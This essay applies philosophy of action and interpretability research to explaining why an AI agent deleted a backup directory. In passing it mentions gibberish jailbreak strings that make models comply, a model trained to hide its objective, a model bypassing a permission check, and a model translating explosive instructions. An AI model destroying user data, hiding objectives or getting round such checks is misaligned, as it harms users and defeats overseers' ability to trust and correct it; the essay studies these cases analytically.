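Even if the reasons belong to the network or the Assistant, it may not have a single set of beliefs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating why models do alarming things, describes three difficulties that come mostly from Jack Lindsey, who also co-authored the persona paper.

A model may have a belief at one point in the text and lack it at another. A network computes separate activations at each token, and later positions can draw on earlier ones but may not. The activations might represent the directory as a backup while the agent reads the file listing but not while it writes the command. In a small, visible example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then took that back and apologised. They guess that the network was trying to combine two incompatible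 ideas of the Assistant, as someone who says no to simple arithmetic questions and as someone who knows arithmetic.

Another is that one circuit (a group of components that together do some job) may drive a behaviour while another circuit represents it as bad. Lindsey's remaining point is that the network may shape the output in ways the Assistant is unaware of. For example, researchers have used automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with requests they would normally refuse. The Assistant has presumably not decided that those requests are acceptable. Marks and colleagues compare this to changing what a character does by getting the author drunk.

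In reply, the post takes something like Dennett's intentional stance and defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. This is sensible for prediction, since a factor can be useful even if no single circuit corresponds to it. It is less useful for explaining a single deletion, because someone who is generally hasty may have had another reason this time. Similarly, Davidson's driver usually signals his turns, but he may have raised his arm this time to wave to a friend.

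### Davidson's divided mind

Human beings are also inconsistent, and Davidson thought some of their inconsistencies require us to treat one mind as several. Irrationality puzzled him because it is "a failure within the house of reason", not a mere absence of reason (Davidson, 2004, *Paradoxes of Irrationality*). If we explain it too well, we make it rational, but if we attribute too much incoherence to someone, we lose the background against which anything counts as irrational.

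Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, discusses a man who insults someone called Wayne although he judges, all things considered, that he should not. His desire to insult Wayne is a reason for the insult, but his other reasons outweigh it. The man also accepts the principle that one should act on one's best judgement. His desire is not a reason to ignore that principle; it merely causes him to do so.

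To allow for such causes, Davidson takes three ideas from Freud. First, the mind contains semi-independent structures of thoughts, desires and memories. Second, each structure is enough like a person for its beliefs and wants to combine and produce actions. Third, some effects of one structure on another are like those of physical forces, with no reason involved. A person can then believe one thing and also its opposite without believing the contradiction, because the two beliefs are kept in separate structures. Amen stresses that this is a way of interpreting people and makes no claim about depth psychology.

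The philosopher John Heil thinks partitioning the mind is unnecessary, since a desire may just be stronger than its owner's assessment of it warrants. Amen replies that this describes how someone comes to act against his judgement but doesn't explain the conflict with his own principle. 太田 (Ōta, 2005) rejects the partitioning in *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか?*, a paper on how to explain irrational beliefs, because it seems inconsistent with Davidson's holism. If a belief is what it is only through its connections with many others, separating some beliefs from the rest seems to threaten their identity.

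A network in which one circuit drives the deletion while another represents it as wrong is much like the man who insults Wayne, but differs in at least two ways. First, each of Davidson's parts contains enough connected beliefs and wants to make an action intelligible, while a circuit that represents "this is bad" might be connected to hardly anything. Second, Davidson draws the boundary where relations between reasons break down. Researchers find such circuits by measuring and intervening, and the boundaries they find need not have anything to do with reasons.

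Davidson's account also presupposes a largely rational person who accepts the principle he violates. The Assistant may be such a person if its rule against destroying data holds across most of what it does. If the rule is just a pattern that is active only in some contexts, the deletion violates nothing the agent accepts and would be non-rational rather than irrational. Alice and Bob, by contrast, could each have a complete and consistent set of attitudes, as Davidson's parts should, but neither breaks a principle of their own.

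### The deployed system

Much of what an agent acts on is outside the network. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a capacity missing from a bare model may appear once engineers add a harness, and they compare the files the harness maintains to a notebook. On the "extended" view of cognition, a notebook that someone reliably consults can serve the same function as memory and should count as part of that person's thinking.

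Suppose the network reads in a memory file from last month that the directory contains old build output, and deletes the directory. The system already had this false belief, stored in the file, before the network began processing the new task. Correcting the note would probably have prevented the deletion, whereas a better network might still have made the same mistake. Or suppose the developer mentioned the backup early on, and the harness later dropped that part of the conversation to save space. The fact may survive in a log, but if nothing consults the log, the stored fact fails the notebook condition, and it would be wrong to say that the system knew about the backup.

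In a system of several agents, the belief and the desire that make up a primary reason can belong to different ones. For example, one agent surveys the disk and recognises that a directory is a backup, but reports only its size. Another agent, which wants to free space, deletes the directory because it is the largest item on the list. The second agent deleted the backup by mistake, and the first, which knew what it was, deleted nothing. Attributing both agents' states to the whole system would imply that it knowingly destroyed the backup, even though no part of it combined that knowledge with the decision to delete.

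A reasonable rule is to attribute the reason to the smallest unit that contains the belief, the pro attitude and the connection between them. Investigators can look for that unit by changing one component at a time, such as correcting the memory file, replacing the network but keeping the same prompts and files, or keeping the network and changing the description of the assistant. If only correcting the memory file prevents the deletion, the false belief was in that file. If changing the description is enough, the assistant character is the better place to look. If the network writes the same command whatever character it is playing, the deletion may not have been reasonable from the standpoint of the network, the character or the whole system.

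## From having a reason to acting on it

After investigators find the part of a system that held a belief and a matching pro attitude, they still have to show that the pair caused the action. Suppose they read the activations of the agent that deleted the backup and find that it represented the directory as old build files while writing the command. If it also wanted disk space, it had a reason to delete the directory. But the representation may have made no difference, because the agent might delete the largest directory on any full disk, whatever it believes the directory contains.

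Rerunning the agent with a different belief, aim or situation makes Davidson's "because" testable, although the test needs some care.

### Intending an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention using this kind of comparison. An agent intends to cause an outcome *o* with an action *a* if another action *a′* would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause *o* too. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

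The disk example works the same way once the outcomes have numbers. Suppose finishing the build is worth 10 to the agent, the agent can only delete the directory or leave it, and the build cannot finish without more space. An agent that believes the directory holds only leftovers expects 10 from deleting it and 0 from leaving it. If there were guaranteed to be enough space even if the agent left the directory, leaving it would also be worth 10, so the agent intended to free space. If instead the backup were guaranteed to be lost either way, leaving the directory would still be worth 0 because the build still could not finish, so the agent did not intend to lose the backup.

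The table repeats this for agents with other beliefs and aims. One knows about the backup and values losing it at −3. Another cares only about destroying the backup, which it values at 10. The last values finishing the build at 10 and destroying the backup at 5.

| Agent | Value of deleting | Value of leaving, if space is guaranteed | Value of leaving, if the backup is lost anyway | Intended outcome |
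|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the directory for leftovers | 10 | 10 | 0 | Free space |
| Knows about the backup, cares more about the build | 7 | 10 | −3 | Free space |
| Wants only to destroy the backup | 10 | 0 | 10 | Lost backup |
| Wants both | 15 | 10 | 5 | Both |

For the agent that wants both outcomes, guaranteeing only one does not make leaving the directory as good as deleting it, but guaranteeing both does. Ward and colleagues therefore allow that an agent can intend a set of outcomes jointly, provided that guaranteeing a smaller set would not be enough. This condition excludes side effects that play no part in the agent's reasons for acting. For example, someone who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax intends all three outcomes, but she does not intend to be signed up for the newsletter that comes with donating.

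In the formal version, a causal model represents the agent's beliefs about how its decision, other events and its utility depend on one another. An agent that follows a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) intends the outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed at the values it would have under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes, in no smaller set of circumstances, satisfies the inequality. Here E[U] is the utility the agent expects. The clause about circumstances matters when luck is involved. If an automatic clean-up would have freed the space on some nights anyway, the agent does not intentionally free it on those nights.

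Ward and colleagues prove that when an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. An agent that mistakes the directory for leftover files can't intend to lose the backup, because its model doesn't include that effect. The agent that knew about the backup didn't intend to lose it either, because the definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent, which requires wanting the outcome. It leaves out indirect intent, which extends to near-certain side effects.

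### Inferring intention from behaviour

Investigators rarely know an agent's beliefs and utilities, so they can't fill in such a table. The definition also assumes that the agent's choice follows from its beliefs and utilities, which is part of what they want to find out. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the definition. Investigators fix the outcome, run the agent again and see whether its policy changes. If it does, the agent intended the outcome.

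They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, guaranteeing that it would get the coin, it still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its journey. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped making the journey once it was guaranteed to get the coin, so it had intended to get the coin.

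The behavioural definition matches the original one only if the agent is robustly optimal (it finds a policy with the highest expected utility under every intervention) and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues argue that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change is evidence that it had intended to get the user medical help.

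Another of their tests was harder to interpret. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or it may have recognised this from the start and given more weight to avoiding harm once it saw the name.

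The same thing could easily happen with the backup. To find out whether the agent wanted the backup gone, an investigator might tell it that the backup will be wiped tonight in any case. An agent that had mistaken the directory for leftover files would learn from this that it was a backup, and might well leave it alone. Because its behaviour changed when the loss was guaranteed, an investigator using the naive test would wrongly conclude that it had wanted the loss. As a control, the investigator can tell the agent that the directory is a backup without saying that anyone will wipe it. If the agent then leaves the directory alone, the information changed its behaviour and the guarantee was irrelevant.

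A test can also mislead when the agent's behavior doesn't change. Suppose the agent wanted space but also had a standing instruction to keep the disk tidy. If an investigator adds a larger disk and the agent still deletes the directory, it may have acted for both reasons originally, with tidiness alone now enough. The investigator would have to remove both reasons together to see the behavior change. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible, so investigators need to start with a fairly good list of candidate reasons.

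### What activation-reading tools report

Investigators can look for candidates inside the network. They can use activation-reading tools to see what a model's activations seem to represent, without changing them. Anthropic's auditors used one such tool, the sparse autoencoder, on the model with a hidden objective. Another, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations it receives as input. An investigator could ask it what the agent took the directory to be.

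*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a third tool, which uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of it. The second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between *h* and the rebuilt version, so the description has to carry as much of the activation's content as possible. The trained pairs account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

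That objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The developers keep them in ordinary English mainly by first training both models on summaries of text. The descriptions also contain made-up details. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, a description may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find the general themes more reliable than the details, and trust a claim more when it recurs across several neighbouring tokens.

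The researchers also tested whether a plan read from a model's activations influenced what it wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the natural-language autoencoder described a plan to rhyme on "rabbit", which was evidence that the model had such a plan. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, a house and some cheese, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations, a technique called steering. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, which was evidence that the plan influenced the model's writing, although the method worked only about half the time and some of the lines were garbled.

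A feature can also be present without causing the model's response. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) note that when training makes a model misbehave, the features whose activity changes most need not be the ones that cause the misbehaviour. They also distinguish features that *could* produce a given response from features that *did*. To estimate which features did, they multiply how strongly the response depends on a feature by how far that feature's activity on the prompt departs from its average. A feature with a strong influence on the response therefore scores zero when its activity is average, much as a reason that someone had but did not act on is not part of Davidson's explanation. Because the score is an approximation, they check it by steering. Steering the features selected by the score changed behaviour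 more, on average, than steering those whose activity had changed most.

Their strongest feature causes behaviour but is a poor reason for it. The feature responds to outraged political writing, and strengthening it increased two rather different faults, broad misbehaviour in one experiment and undue agreement with a user's beliefs in another. A taste for outrage isn't an intelligible reason for a model to tell users what they want to hear.

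### Can the readings predict what a change would do?

An explanation of why an agent did something should help people predict what it would have done had things been different. In *Would this change your answer?*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use this standard to test the three kinds of tool just described. They first needed a large set of behaviours with known counterfactuals, so they built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to produce it.

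In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, typically as 2 to 9. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b" and nothing else changed, it made the error in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had led it to the wrong range.

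CHIVE finds such cases automatically. It draws 30 responses from a model for each prompt, and most of the prompts come from real conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour and chooses a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, draws new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A judge scores how well the results support the investigator's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong, so they treat only the measured rates as ground truth. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moves the rate by 15 or less. They also filter out edits that change several things at once, effects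 that do not reproduce and behaviours without a concrete cause.

They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs it could also query one of the tools up to five times. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen edit that mattered gets a higher probability than one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Claude scored 0.814 from the transcript alone. It scored 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder, so none of the tools helped. They didn't help with a second target model either, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and Gemini did considerably worse with two of them. Allowing more queries made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 search overnight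 for better ways to use the tools.

The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript. Of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour, only three had descriptions stating that the feature caused the behaviour.

Sometimes a reading pointed to the wrong cause. A user asked Gemma what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about naming famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity. But Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it was the default setting of a different tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The reading fitted the action well, as loneliness and a favourite programme both fit turning on the television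 in Davidson's example, but it led Opus to the wrong prediction.

Karvonen and colleagues note several limits to this result. They let the predictor read activations but not change them, because steering would come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore doesn't count against steering, and nobody knows how well a perfect reader could have done. The activations may lack the causal information, or current tools may miss it. Similar tools did help in earlier audits of models with an implanted quirk, but there the quirk shows up as content with no source in the prompt, whereas in CHIVE's cases the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt. The test also covers only behaviours that a clean edit can explain. Investigators most need such tools when no clean edit exists, for instance to find out whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested affected its behaviour.

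The tools have a more modest use in suggesting hypotheses, but they may not be essential even for that. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had diagnosed with their autoencoder, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. The models named the diagnosed cause within three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts.

This matters for how people read system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's testing. The blog summary *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) observes that system cards often use activation readings to claim what a model believed, such as that its bypass of a permission check was legitimate. Such a claim can be worth knowing for its own sake, but it isn't yet a causal claim. It reassures people only if they assume that the model would otherwise have respected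 the check, which the reading doesn't test. Many readings are also taken after the act, and a representation of a past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as "suggestive evidence" until an experiment supports them. By that standard, a reading of "old build files" explains the deletion only if the agent would not have deleted a directory that it took for something else.

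Asking the model itself does not obviously solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on CHIVE's results to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the trained models predicted this about as well as Opus did from reading the same transcripts. But a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well, so there was no evidence that the models had special access to the causes of their own behaviour.

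### When the right reason causes the action in the wrong way

Even a successful intervention can leave the explanation incomplete. Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief so unnerve him that his grip slackens and the other man falls. The want and the belief caused the movement, and their content would justify it in Davidson's thin sense, but the climber never chose to let go. Brewer takes the case to show that a reason can cause what someone does, and make sense of it, without being the reason for which she did it. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains.

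A causal chain can also deviate after the agent has acted. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally, but the climber did nothing intentionally, so in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* Keil doesn't count the loosening of the climber's grip as an action.

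Davidson answers that the reason must cause the action "in the right way", but he never says what that way is. Hossein Khani reports in *Davidson on Pure Intending* (2021) that Davidson could not see how to do so without an account of how people reach decisions from conflicting evidence and desires. Keil thinks Davidson was right not to try. Requiring an intention as well as a want doesn't help, since the climber could intend to let go and then lose his grip from nerves before acting on that intention. Requiring that events follow the agent's plan is not enough either, because all events depart from plans a little. Neuroscientists could not settle the matter by themselves, because nothing in nature marks a causal chain as deviant, just as a medicine's side effects differ from its main effects only in being unwanted.

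Something like the pigs case could happen in the disk example. The agent's delete command might fail, and the error might set off a clean-up script that empties some other directory. The agent would get the space it wanted, but not in the way it intended, and the logs would show this.

A counterpart to the climber is harder to spot. Suppose the agent considers deleting the backup, because that would free space. It writes out the directory's path several times while it weighs the idea, and decides against it. It then sets out to delete a different directory, but the much-repeated path ends up in the command. The agent's want and its belief about the backup caused the deletion, since without them it would never have written the path, and they would make the deletion intelligible. But it had decided not to delete the backup. The case is invented, though Gemma's copying of "xqc" shows that a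 model can pick up a name from an irrelevant part of its prompt. (Whether models also have something like the climber's nerves is a question about emotion-like states.)

The test that fixes the outcome would get this case wrong. If the disk had plenty of space, the agent would never have considered the backup, the path would not have been in its text, and the directory would have survived. The behavioural definition therefore implies that the agent deleted the backup in order to free space. Ward and colleagues discuss a nervous driver who, on his way to kill his uncle, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Their definition handles this case correctly because the driver did not believe that the pedestrian was his uncle. It wouldn't handle the climber, who knows whom he is holding, because it assumes that the agent chose what it did.

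A better test follows from one of the repairs philosophers have proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes accounts on which an intentional movement must be sensitive to information about what needs doing. A climber who lets go on purpose will open his hand wider if the rope turns out to be sticky, but the unnerved climber won't. Investigators can check an agent for the same sensitivity by keeping its deliberation in place and varying the details. They might add the information that the directory is almost empty, while leaving every mention of its path. If the agent chose the directory to free up space, it should no longer try to delete it, whereas a copied path would probably still turn up in the command. They might also make the first delete command fail. An agent acting on the reason should then look for another way to delete the same directory, unlike one that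 copied the path by accident. Investigators can restart the agent from the same point many times and compare how often it responds in each way.

Such tests can reveal more when the action lasts longer. Harry Frankfurt held that a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it is happening, and Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues for replacing causal theories of action with this idea. A single delete command leaves little time for guidance. If the agent spends ten steps finding the directory, checking its size, getting past a permission error and confirming that the space is free, there is far more to test, and an accident becomes much less plausible.

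The same caution applies to steering, because steering can itself produce the expected behaviour in the wrong way. If strengthening a "free space" feature makes an agent delete directories, the steering may have given the agent the aim of freeing space, or it may just have disrupted its choice of commands. The garbled couplets about mice suggest that some disruption is common. The evidence for an aim would be stronger if the steered agent also checked how much space it had gained and stopped deleting once there was enough.

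## Explaining actions without appeal to inner causes

Davidson never explained what it takes for a reason to cause an action "in the right way". Because this problem has lasted so long, some philosophers have returned to the view that reasons explain actions without causing them, as Stueber (2019) recounts in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*. If these philosophers are right, investigators of AI agents have a much easier job, because they can explain the deleted backup by the agent's aim and its belief about what the directory was, without first showing that either one produced the command.

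### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), published six years before Davidson's paper, Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. Someone who answers "for no particular reason" still accepts the question, while someone who answers "I wasn't aware I was doing that" rejects it.

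In Anscombe's main example, a man works a pump that fills the water tank of a house, and he knows that the water is poisoned. He is moving his arm because he is pumping, he is pumping to fill the tank, and he is filling the tank to poison the people who live there. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing, and none mentions a mental event that set his arm in motion. Anscombe thought it would be absurd to read such a chain of reasoning as a report of mental processes. Instead, it describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions", a phrase that Dennett (1991) quotes in *Real Patterns*.

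The disk example has the same order. The agent writes a command to delete the directory, deletes the directory to free space, and frees space to finish the build. If the agent mistook the directory for leftover files, it can reject the question "Why are you destroying the backup?" because it doesn't know it is doing so. If it wrote the wrong name by accident, it can reject even the question "Why are you deleting this directory?" Anscombe's question therefore distinguishes the mistake from the slip without any claim about causes.

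She also holds that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, much as they know without looking whether their legs are crossed. She imagines a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if they don't match the detective's notes, the mistake is in the notes. An agent's knowledge of its own intentional action resembles the list. When an agent means to delete one directory and names another, it has failed to follow its plan, though the plan may be faultless.

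Davidson objected that someone can do a thing intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. A man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he made it intentionally. A further problem is that when a language-model agent reads back its command, the command appears in the same record as tool results, so the agent's knowledge of it looks more like the detective's than the shopper's. A plan the agent wrote beforehand could serve as the list, but only if the command depended on the plan, and whether it did is a causal question.

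### Showing the point of an action

Later anti-causalists hold that a reason explanation shows the point of an action and does not cite its cause. A developer who learns that the agent deleted the directory to free space can see what counted in favor of deleting it. On this view, she understands the deletion as an action, and learning that some internal state triggered the command would add nothing to that understanding.

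Anti-causalists can accept that the command had causes and argue that a reason explanation only presupposes them. When we explain a chess player's bishop move by the threat to her queen, we take for granted that her arm works. She couldn't have moved the bishop otherwise, but her arm isn't part of the explanation. Similarly, the explanation of the deletion presupposes a working network and a harness that executes the agent's commands.

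Their view also avoids a well-known difficulty about mental causes. Stueber summarises Jaegwon Kim's argument that if physical causes account for everything that happens in the physical world, it is hard to see what mental states could contribute. The difficulty is especially vivid for a network, since arithmetic on its inputs and weights settles how probable each next token is. If a reason explanation is not a causal explanation, it doesn't compete with the arithmetic. (Davidson's own answer is that mental events are physical events under another description, so they don't compete either.)

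In the disk example, an anti-causalist would say that the agent deleted the directory in order to free space and wrongly took it for leftovers. Davidson's challenge arises when the agent has a second reason, such as the standing instruction to keep the disk tidy. Both reasons make sense of the deletion, so the anti-causalist has to explain what makes one of them the reason the agent acted on.

An anti-causalist could answer that the agent was aiming at space if it was ready to adjust its behaviour to that aim, for instance by choosing another directory if this one turned out to be empty. This answer gives us the right things to check, but a causalist will ask why the agent was ready to adjust, if not because the aim was controlling its commands. The comparison with the chess player's arm doesn't help here. A working arm is common to every explanation of her move, so it can go unmentioned,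 but a link between the need for space and the deletion is what distinguishes the first explanation from the tidiness explanation.

Stueber agrees with Davidson that beliefs and desires are someone's reasons for acting only if they cause the action, but he disagrees about what it takes for them to cause it in "the right way". Davidson's phrase suggests some special feature of the particular belief and desire, or of the chain that leads from them to the movement. Stueber thinks that a state counts as a reason only through its connections with the rest of a person's mind. A reason moves the person as a consideration in favour of acting, whereas a tickle just makes him sneeze. This view keeps the anti-causalists' idea that reasons show the point of an action, while still treating reasons as causes.

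### Dennett's three stances

Dennett thinks people find beliefs by looking for patterns in behaviour, and that these patterns needn't correspond to separate items inside the head, though he doesn't deny that beliefs have effects. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduces the idea with a chess computer, whose next move an opponent might try to predict in three ways.

From the physical stance, a chess computer's opponent would work out its move from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. From the design stance, he would follow the program step by step, assuming that every part works as designed. By 1971, the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. So he takes the intentional stance and assumes that the machine wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and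 will choose the most rational move. This prediction is riskier, because it fails whenever the program has a weakness, but it may be the only practical one.

Such predictions can be too easy to make. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considers the lectern in his lecture room. Someone could correctly predict that it won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But they already knew it wouldn't move, and chose the belief and desire to fit. Investigators run the same risk when they infer the agent's belief from the deletion. "It thought the files were junk" explains nothing unless it also lets them predict something they didn't already know, such as what the agent will do with a directory that plainly isn't junk.

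Dennett holds that an attribution is correct if it belongs to the most predictive interpretation of the system as a whole, and he insists that this is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who can predict, from physics alone, every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. They miss a real pattern if they don't see that the stockbroker could have placed the same order by countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. Similarly, an agent can delete a directory with many different commands, and an investigator who attends only to the exact text of one will miss what they have in common.

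Two different interpretations of the same person can also be equally successful. Dennett illustrates this with six frames of 900 dots, each showing the same row of black bars with a different amount of random noise. He counts a pattern as real if using it to describe the dots, exceptions included, takes less information than listing them one by one. Jones and Brown could both get rich betting on further dots, even if Jones assumes plain bars and accepts many errors while Brown uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer. They may also both do well at predicting what a person called Ella will do, though they attribute different beliefs to her. Their predictions will sometimes conflict, even on whether she will take her own life, and each will dismiss some failures as noise. Dennett holds that if neither can learn anything from the other's successes, no deeper fact decides which of them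 has described her real beliefs.

In the disk example, one developer might say that the agent cares about data but didn't recognise the backup, while her colleague says that it recognised the backup but didn't care. Both interpretations fit the deletion, but they will usually predict different actions in other cases, for instance when the agent finds a clearly labelled backup on another full disk. If they predicted the agent's actions equally well over a long run of varied tasks, Dennett would say that there was no further fact about which was correct.

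That attitude is reasonable for someone betting on a long series, but less so for someone trying to explain one deletion. Dennett grants that in Ella's last moments the evidence would swing towards one interpretation. He replies that foreseeing this would require the design or physical stance, and that both interpreters had agreed to treat such details as noise. People have little choice but to ignore such details when interpreting each other. Investigators of an AI agent have much less excuse, because they often have the full record, the activations and the ability to restart the agent from any step.

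### Explanations that justify decisions

Dennett's approach may be better suited to judging whether a decision was justified. A prisoner whom a machine has classed as likely to reoffend wants to know whether the grounds were good, and may have no use for a description of the network. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that a belief-desire explanation is often enough for this purpose, even if it doesn't match how the system computes its answers.

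He requires the explanation to have an intentional structure, or something close to one, so that a person can follow it as a piece of reasoning. It must also track the system's behaviour, meaning that it lets people predict the system's outputs, including those on new inputs, significantly better than chance. Prediction alone is not enough, because someone could run a copy of the system and predict it perfectly without understanding it.

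Zerilli argues partly by comparing machines with humans. When a council bans tall buildings, residents ask for its reasons, not for scans of the councillors' brains. Brains and deep networks are both too complicated to follow step by step, so he sees no general reason to demand more explanation from a machine that does a human's job. He also cites an image classifier that researchers found was telling wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. The simple explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" is enough to show that the classification was unjustified, because snow is not a feature of wolves.

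The developer can judge the deletion in a similar way. Suppose we can predict fairly well which directories the agent deletes by assuming it believes that large, old directories are leftovers. She can then conclude, without examining the network's internals, that the deletion was unjustified, because backups are often large and old too.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explanations of this kind because they aren't faithful to what the model computes. Zerilli replies that an idealised explanation can still be good, as long as it predicts. He wants a deeper, design-level explanation when the belief-desire explanation predicts badly, when the system is too simple for its output to count as a decision, or when nobody can tell whether the system's reason is a good one. For example, if a medical system finds that pneumonia patients with asthma recover better, doctors can't judge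 its advice until they know that hospitals treat those patients more aggressively. He also accepts that people need deeper explanations to repair malfunctions and to control or improve a system.

Zerilli's defence is weakest for agents. He is writing about systems that learn to classify or score cases from labelled examples, and he assumes that they are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. He admits that a human parole officer's decisions remain obscure until any ulterior motive is known. The Claude model that Anthropic trained to hide its objective shows that developers can no longer assume a system is acting in good faith. An explanation based on an agent's official task might fit its behaviour well until pursuing a hidden objective required something different.

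### Predicting whether a fix will hold

The difference between these accounts matters most when someone tries to prevent the next failure. Suppose the developer changes the harness so that "only copy" appears beside any directory that has no duplicate. In twenty trial builds, the agent leaves those directories alone. She now wants to let it manage a customer database, where the warnings will be worded differently, and she needs to know whether the fix will still work.

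Anscombe and the anti-causalists can help her choose what kind of fix to try. Labeling the directory corrects the agent's mistake about what it holds, and a larger disk removes the agent's reason to free space. But either fix works only if the agent's commands keep following its plans in the new setting, and she can't learn from these accounts whether they will.

On Dennett's view, if the best interpretation is that the agent wants to preserve data and now knows which data is irreplaceable, any wording that conveys this should have the same effect. Dennett compares the crowds that a "Free Lunch" sign would draw in New York and in Tokyo. What passers-by take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd far better than the sign's colour or lettering does. But the agent may have learned only to avoid anything marked "only copy". The twenty trials fit both interpretations, so the developer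 should reword the label and run the agent again.

Her test would be causal, which Dennett would accept. He uses the sign example to illustrate his claim that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has thereby found a causal power, which people can test by manipulating variables. He still requires a belief to make a causal difference, though he doesn't require a distinct inner state behind each one.

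When conditions are hard to test beforehand, the developer needs to know how the system works. For example, on a long task, the harness may shorten the record and drop a warning label, and the agent will then delete data it would otherwise have spared. A developer can't foresee this from the intentional stance, which starts from an assumption about what information the agent has. Dennett assigns the intentional stance to the machine's opponent, the design stance to the person who redesigns it, and the physical stance, the only one from which anyone can predict a breakdown, to the person who repairs it. A developer who is fixing an agent therefore needs the design stance, and sometimes the physical stance.

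An explanation can predict a model's behaviour but mislead someone who wants to change it, as one of Zerilli's examples shows. A model scores prisoners by age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data, but it has no information about race. An explanation that cites race may predict the scores well, which Zerilli thinks would make it valuable, though somewhat misleading. But someone who relied on it might remove every mention of race from the prisoners' files without changing the scores. The explanation could also stop predicting the scores in a region where the correlation was weaker. Zerilli's position allows for this, because he thinks control and repair require deeper explanations. An explanation that is adequate for an appeal may therefore not be adequate for fixing the model.

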